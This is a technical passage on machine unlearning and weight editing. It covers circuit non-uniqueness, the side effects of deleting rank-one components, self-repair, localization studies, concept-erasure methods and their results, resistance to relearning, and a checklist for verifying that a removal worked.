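The number of explanations overstates the problem for someone who wants to delete a behavior, because different readings of the same sub-network don't necessarily change the edit, though different sub-networks can. For example, in one sub-network with 24 valid readings, two differ only in whether a neuron computes "P or Q" or just "P", where P means that the two inputs aren't both true and Q means that neither is true. P is true whenever Q is, so the two readings agree on every possible input, and both involve the same neurons.

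### Stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply to their argument, that stricter criteria would rule out many of these explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which preferring the smallest explanation leaves a tie. A network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Node A alone reproduces the network's behavior, and so does node B alone, so the two explanations are equally small.

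Forcing a node to a new value can distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit equally well. If X is 0 and someone sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that contains only A, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes. Adding tests like these never enlarges the set of explanations that match the network on every test, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will separate the alternatives.

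In real models, stricter criteria have helped only partly. Chen and colleagues found two circuits with perfect accuracy on the Mary-and-John task that shared only 4.1% of their connections. With another search method, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6% to 34% when they required circuits to match the model's full next-token distribution instead of just giving the right answer. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies a network based on an animal's neural wiring, found only one smallest circuit at an error tolerance of 0.05 but at least three of similar size at 0.10. So the number of explanations that pass depends partly on how much error the analyst accepts.

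### Useful without being unique

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this for its copying task. Connections found with tokens of one frequency usually helped with tokens of other frequencies too. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the settings of a circuit search on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and found much less agreement. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, barely more than chance. The most common conclusion was that early layers did most of the computation, and the next most common was that late layers did. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits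 were right only about half the time, so some of the disagreement is between poor explanations rather than equally good ones.

### Two explanations, two edits

Both replies are limited when the goal is to delete a behavior. In the network with nodes A and B, an explanation that uses either node alone works for predicting the output. But an editor who relies on the explanation with only A will delete only A, and B will still produce the behavior. The stricter test leads the editor to delete both nodes, which is the correct edit.

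Suppose a network outputs 1 only if nodes A and B are both 1. The correct explanation includes both nodes, but deleting either one removes the behavior. If other tasks use A and none use B, deleting B is better. So even a unique explanation doesn't always determine which node to delete.

In language models, different sets of neurons can also produce the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes two-step questions in which replacing the activations of 12 neurons could make the model prefer the intermediate step, such as "Simba", to the final answer, "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it alone. These were temporary changes to activations, not deletions, but an editor would face the same choice. Both subsets pass the test on the target question, so the editor has to compare what else each one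 changes.

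## What a safe removal requires

For a single layer, an editor can calculate how much a deletion will change on the retained data before making the edit.

### The change in one layer

Deleting the component u vᵀ changes the layer's output on an input x by −u(vᵀx). Averaged over the retained data, the squared length of this change is

mean squared change = |u|² vᵀΣv, where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

The matrix Σ is the second moment of the retained inputs. The change is zero only if no retained input has a component along v.

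The editor shouldn't subtract the mean before calculating Σ. As Ronchetti (2026) points out in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, a linear layer acts on the whole activation, including its mean. If every retained input has a component of exactly 5 along v, the variance along v is zero, but the deletion still shifts every output by −5u.

Removing a block of components that add up to S causes a mean squared change equal to the trace of SΣSᵀ. This can be more or less than the sum of the changes from removing each component separately, because the components' contributions can reinforce or cancel each other.

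### Whole blocks and parts of blocks

The formula for a block contains only the sum S, which stays the same no matter how an analyst factors it. So an editor who wants to delete a whole block doesn't need to know how to divide it, and analysts who disagree about every component would make the same edit, with the same side effects.

The true basis matters when part of the block has to stay. In the two-by-two example, deleting both components leaves the zero matrix, whether the analyst used rows, columns or singular vectors. Deleting unit 1 and keeping unit 2 requires the row split, because a deletion based on columns or singular vectors damages unit 2. An editor can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a block that contains only unwanted behavior, but larger blocks are more likely to contain something worth keeping. For example, the low-curvature block that held memorized text also held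 arithmetic.

### Why the true units are not enough

Deleting exactly the right unit can still have side effects. In the example, W = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], unit 1 reads along v₁ = (1, 0), and unit 2 reads along v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose v₂ is a retained input. W maps it to (0.6, 1). Unit 2 supplies the 1, and unit 1 supplies the 0.6 because the two read directions overlap. Deleting unit 1 changes this output to (0, 1).

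To spare v₂ exactly, the editor can instead remove whatever W reads along q = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v₂:

W(I − qqᵀ) = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.6, 0.8]]

The output on v₂ stays at (0.6, 1), but the first output on v₁ falls only from 1 to 0.36. In general, this projection leaves cos²θ of unit 1's response to v₁, where θ is the angle between the two read directions. That is 36% at the 53 degrees here, but it would be 97% at 10 degrees, so the edit would remove almost nothing. The projection still changes the output on v₂ less than weakening unit 1 to 36% of its strength, which would have the same effect on v₁ but lower the first output on v₂ from 0.6 to 0.22.

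A larger edit along q, subtracting 1.25u₁qᵀ from W, removes all of unit 1's output on v₁ and still spares v₂. The cost appears on other inputs:

| Edit | Output on v₁ | Output on v₂ | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| Delete unit 1 | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| Project out q | (0.36, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (0.48, 0.8) |
| Larger edit along q | (0, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) | (0.75, 0.8) |

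The larger edit in effect replaces unit 1 with a new component that responds to (0, 1), an input unit 1 ignored. The edit's size is proportional to 1/sin θ, so it would increase from 1.25 to 5.8 if the read directions were 10 degrees apart. If (0, 1) is also a retained input, the retained inputs span the whole plane, and any nonzero edit affects at least one of them. The editor then has to decide how much of the behavior to leave and how much damage to accept.

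### The tradeoff in trained models

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) uses the average of cos²θ to measure how much a subspace for unwanted knowledge overlaps with one for retained abilities. Its method projects out only the part of the first subspace that is perpendicular to the second, then trains only selected weights.

The removal method was tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, where guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B originally scored 62.1%. When the method could edit 1% of the weights, the score fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. When it could edit 5%, the score fell to 38.8% and the model kept 91.8%. Raising the limit from 1% to 5% therefore lowered the score by only 2.4 more points, but reduced general performance slightly more than the initial 21-point drop did.

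In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether overlap causes such damage by varying the overlap itself. They used gradient masking to train six language models in which biology was separated from other subjects to different degrees. Instead of deleting the reserved weights afterward, they applied three standard unlearning methods, which train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. For the same loss of biology, two of the methods did about four times less damage to the retained subjects in the best-separated models than in the least separated one. The third did about 1.3 times less, and the differences were within the margin of error. Masking may have changed other properties of the models too, but this is the most direct evidence so far that overlap makes removal more damaging to retained knowledge.

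Strict protection can leave little to remove. Ronchetti collects activations on harmless questions that closely match the hazardous ones, and protects the directions that contain 95% of the activations' squared length. These directions take up an average of 8% of the dimensions in the attention matrices that the method edits. Deleting the main hazardous directions from the remaining space preserved at least 99.6% of accuracy on the matched harmless questions. But accuracy on hazardous computer security questions fell only from 41.1% to 39.1% in a Gemma model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in a Granite model. The protection is also incomplete, because an activation with 5% of its squared length outside the protected space has 22% of its length there.

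Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, use a similar projection to remove whole classes, such as cats, from image classifiers. At each stage of the network, they average the activations for each class. From the average for the unwanted class, they subtract everything that a combination of the retained averages can reproduce. What remains gives the direction to remove from the next weight matrix:

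W′ = W(I − αQQᵀ)

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, one for each unwanted class. The strength α, between 0 and 1, is greater in later layers and where a simple classifier more easily tells unwanted classes from retained ones. Hatami and colleagues found that weaker projections left some ability to recognize the unwanted classes, and stronger ones damaged recognition of the retained classes.

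With these strengths, accuracy on the unwanted classes fell to zero in every test. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on the retained classes was 90.3% after one class was removed, compared with 90.7% for a network retrained without that class. But removing 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from the same kind of network reduced retained accuracy from 54.8% to 34.7%, possibly because the method protects only the average activation of each retained class. Individual images vary around that average, and if they vary along a deleted direction q, qᵀΣq is greater than zero.

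Judging by accuracy alone would favor a method that removes nothing from the network. In the same Tiny ImageNet test, blocking the unwanted classes at the output gave 0% accuracy on those classes and 54.9% on the others. Hatami and colleagues also show that lowering one number, the output bias for a class, can greatly reduce accuracy on that class while the network still recognizes it internally.

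### What a calculation for one layer misses

Later layers can erase or amplify a change in a weight matrix's output. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many of the functions after a weight matrix are Lipschitz on the relevant range, meaning that they never stretch the distance between two inputs by more than some factor L. A change of size d before such a function is therefore at most Ld after it. These factors multiply across layers, so if each of 12 layers could double a change, the bound would be 4,096 times the original change.

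*BARRIER* therefore limits the change separately at each edited layer. The limit covers whole ranges of activations instead of only the sampled ones, so it also protects retained inputs whose activations fall between the samples. Where the ranges of unwanted and retained activations overlap, some damage is still unavoidable.

Networks can also compensate for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer seemed to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, switching off the head lowered the model's output score by less than the head's direct contribution, because other parts of the network compensated for part of the loss.

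Self-repair can mislead an editor in two ways. An unwanted behavior may survive the deletion of a component that did produce it. Deleting a component that a retained ability uses may also look harmless because a backup takes over, until a later edit deletes the backup. If deleting a component lowers the output by much less than the component's direct contribution, either problem may be present.

Averages over the retained data can hide rare damage. Suppose component A reads 10 on one retained input in 100,000 and zero on the rest, while component B reads 0.1 on all of them. If their write directions have length one, deleting A causes a mean squared change of 0.001, and deleting B causes one of 0.01. By this measure A looks ten times safer to delete, although deleting it could destroy a rare ability.

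A sample may also miss the rare case. If a pattern occurs independently at an average rate of once per 100,000 tokens, a sample of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 tokens. The check on the numpy and pandas removal used more than 100,000 tokens, which is enough to detect common side effects but too few to detect very rare ones.

Subjects closely related to the unwanted one need particular attention. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, the unlearning methods damaged the model's abilities in medicine, chemistry and environmental science more than in the retained subjects. Those three subjects were not in the data that the methods were meant to preserve. Ronchetti uses matched harmless questions because general web text may not cover the abilities closest to the unwanted one.

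### Does knowing the location help?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an editor should change the weights that store a fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise, restores the activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. Then they replaced the fact with a false one by making a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, trying one layer at a time.

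The tracing result explained 1.6% of the variation in how well these edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing facts than for replacing them. Across all the editing tasks and methods, it explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained. The researchers suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

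In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behavior was stored at the edited location. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of unlearning and also rejected the assumption that finding and changing specific weights removes knowledge effectively.

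Other researchers argue that the problem is how people look for the location. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide. They instead trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and edited the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. These layers presumably look up the sport, while later ones turn it into an answer.

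Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked the question in multiple-choice form, and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. An edit to the later layers can block one way of giving the answer but leave the fact available through other ways of answering.

The clearest test stores knowledge in weights chosen in advance. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group. The researchers then tested whether unlearning methods edited the assigned weights. They scored each method by the probability that a random weight from the assigned set shows more sign of editing than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For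 email addresses in a 1-billion-parameter model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, even though it suppressed the addresses well.

A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915. It also leaked the fewest email addresses after the researchers trained the model further on other people's details. But for numerical details, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

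Together these studies suggest that edits in many places can suppress a fact, but that removing the stored information requires editing the right weights. The planted experiment supports this only for weights assigned in advance. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not confine a memory in this way.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, a method for erasing concepts such as baseball, guns and *Harry Potter*. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the outputs of an MLP layer to describe each neuron's write direction as a combination of features. It selects features that promote words related to the concept, sets those features to negative values in the neurons that contain them most strongly, and rebuilds the write directions.

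This edits part of a neuron and keeps the rest, which is necessary when a neuron serves several behaviors. But it does more than delete, because a negative value makes the neuron counteract the concept whenever the neuron is active.

The researchers tested 11 concepts and compared PISCES with other methods, including RMU and MEMIT, which work very differently from it. RMU trains the model to scramble its internal activations on the unwanted subject, and MEMIT rewrites individual facts in the MLP weights. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. "Similar subjects" are subjects such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the removed concept is *Harry Potter*. For the last column, they retrained the edited model on text that covered the concept but didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

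| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

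On Llama, PISCES and RMU look almost the same until retraining, which restores nearly all the removed knowledge after RMU but only about two-thirds after PISCES. On Gemma, the MEMIT edit resists retraining as well as PISCES does, but the edited model also loses almost half its general knowledge. Broad damage can cause resistance to retraining, so that resistance means little without the other columns.

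Even the best result is far from complete removal. Much of the erased knowledge came back, and similar subjects lost 12% to 16% of their accuracy. The outcome also depended on the autoencoder. On Gemma, concepts whose selected features matched them closely tended to have lower accuracy after erasure (a correlation of −0.72), and general knowledge tended to be lower when more features were selected (−0.64). PISCES edits only MLP layers, so anything the attention layers store about the concept remains.

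### Recovery through further training

Retraining can restore a behavior because the edit left information behind, or because the model learned the behavior again from the new data. If an editor deletes the component that completes "import numpy as" and then trains the model on that line, the model will probably relearn it quickly, since the rest of the network can still use such a component. To tell these explanations apart, researchers retrain on some of the removed facts and test on others. The retraining data doesn't contain the test facts, so if the model recovers them, that suggests it still had them.

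To find the directions along which retraining undoes unlearning, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran PCA on the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B for the facts to be removed. Common unlearning methods mostly changed the activations along the few dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Retraining reversed much less of the change along minor components.

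With a linear approximation of training, they estimate that the share reversed after T retraining steps is

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a positive constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, the formula says that it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

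Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the mean and the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. One test removed the dates of 20th-century events. The researchers then retrained the model on 80% of the removed facts and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, where guessing would score about 25%. "Filtered updates" in the table refers to an earlier method that disrupts MLP outputs and removes dominant directions from each weight update.

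| Method | Dates after unlearning | Dates after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| Filtered updates | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| Filtered updates with MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

RMU alone hid the dates, and retraining brought nearly all of them back. MCU helped in both cases, but with filtered updates, most of its advantage after retraining was already present before retraining, and the accuracy regained fell only from 6.7 to 5.0 points.

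A control experiment supports the focus on dominant directions. On computer security questions, accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when the top 32 directions were excluded from the loss, compared with 37.6% when 32 random directions were excluded. These experiments changed weights by training, so they apply only by analogy to deleting rank-one components. But they suggest that deleting only the largest components of a behavior may leave enough for retraining to rebuild the behavior.

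No removal can resist unlimited training, because even a model that never had the knowledge can learn it. A model after removal should instead be compared with one trained without the unwanted data. Even removal after gradient masking only slowed recovery of the knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends examining the model's weights as well as its behavior, since knowledge can remain in the weights without showing in behavior.

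### Checks for a removal

An editor should set acceptable limits for these measurements before making the edit, because the right limits depend on what the model is for.

| Measurement | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| The trace of SΣSᵀ for the planned deletion, compared with the layer's mean squared output on retained data | The deleted components respond to retained inputs |
| If only part of a block will go, the effects of the same edit under other factorizations that fit equally well | The choice of what to delete within the block is arbitrary |
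| The change in the model's final predictions on retained text not used to design the edit | Later layers amplify a small change |
| The worst change in each group of retained inputs, with rare cases and closely related subjects as separate groups | A good average hides damage to a few abilities |
| The unwanted behavior on reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions | The edit blocks only one route to the answer |
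| The drop in the output, compared with the deleted components' direct contribution | A backup has taken over |
| The same measurements after deleting random components of equal size | The effect doesn't depend on having found the right components |
| How well a simple classifier can detect the removed knowledge in the internal activations, compared with a model trained without it | The edit only suppresses the output |
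| Accuracy on removed facts after retraining on other removed facts, compared with a model that never learned either | The weights still contain the knowledge |
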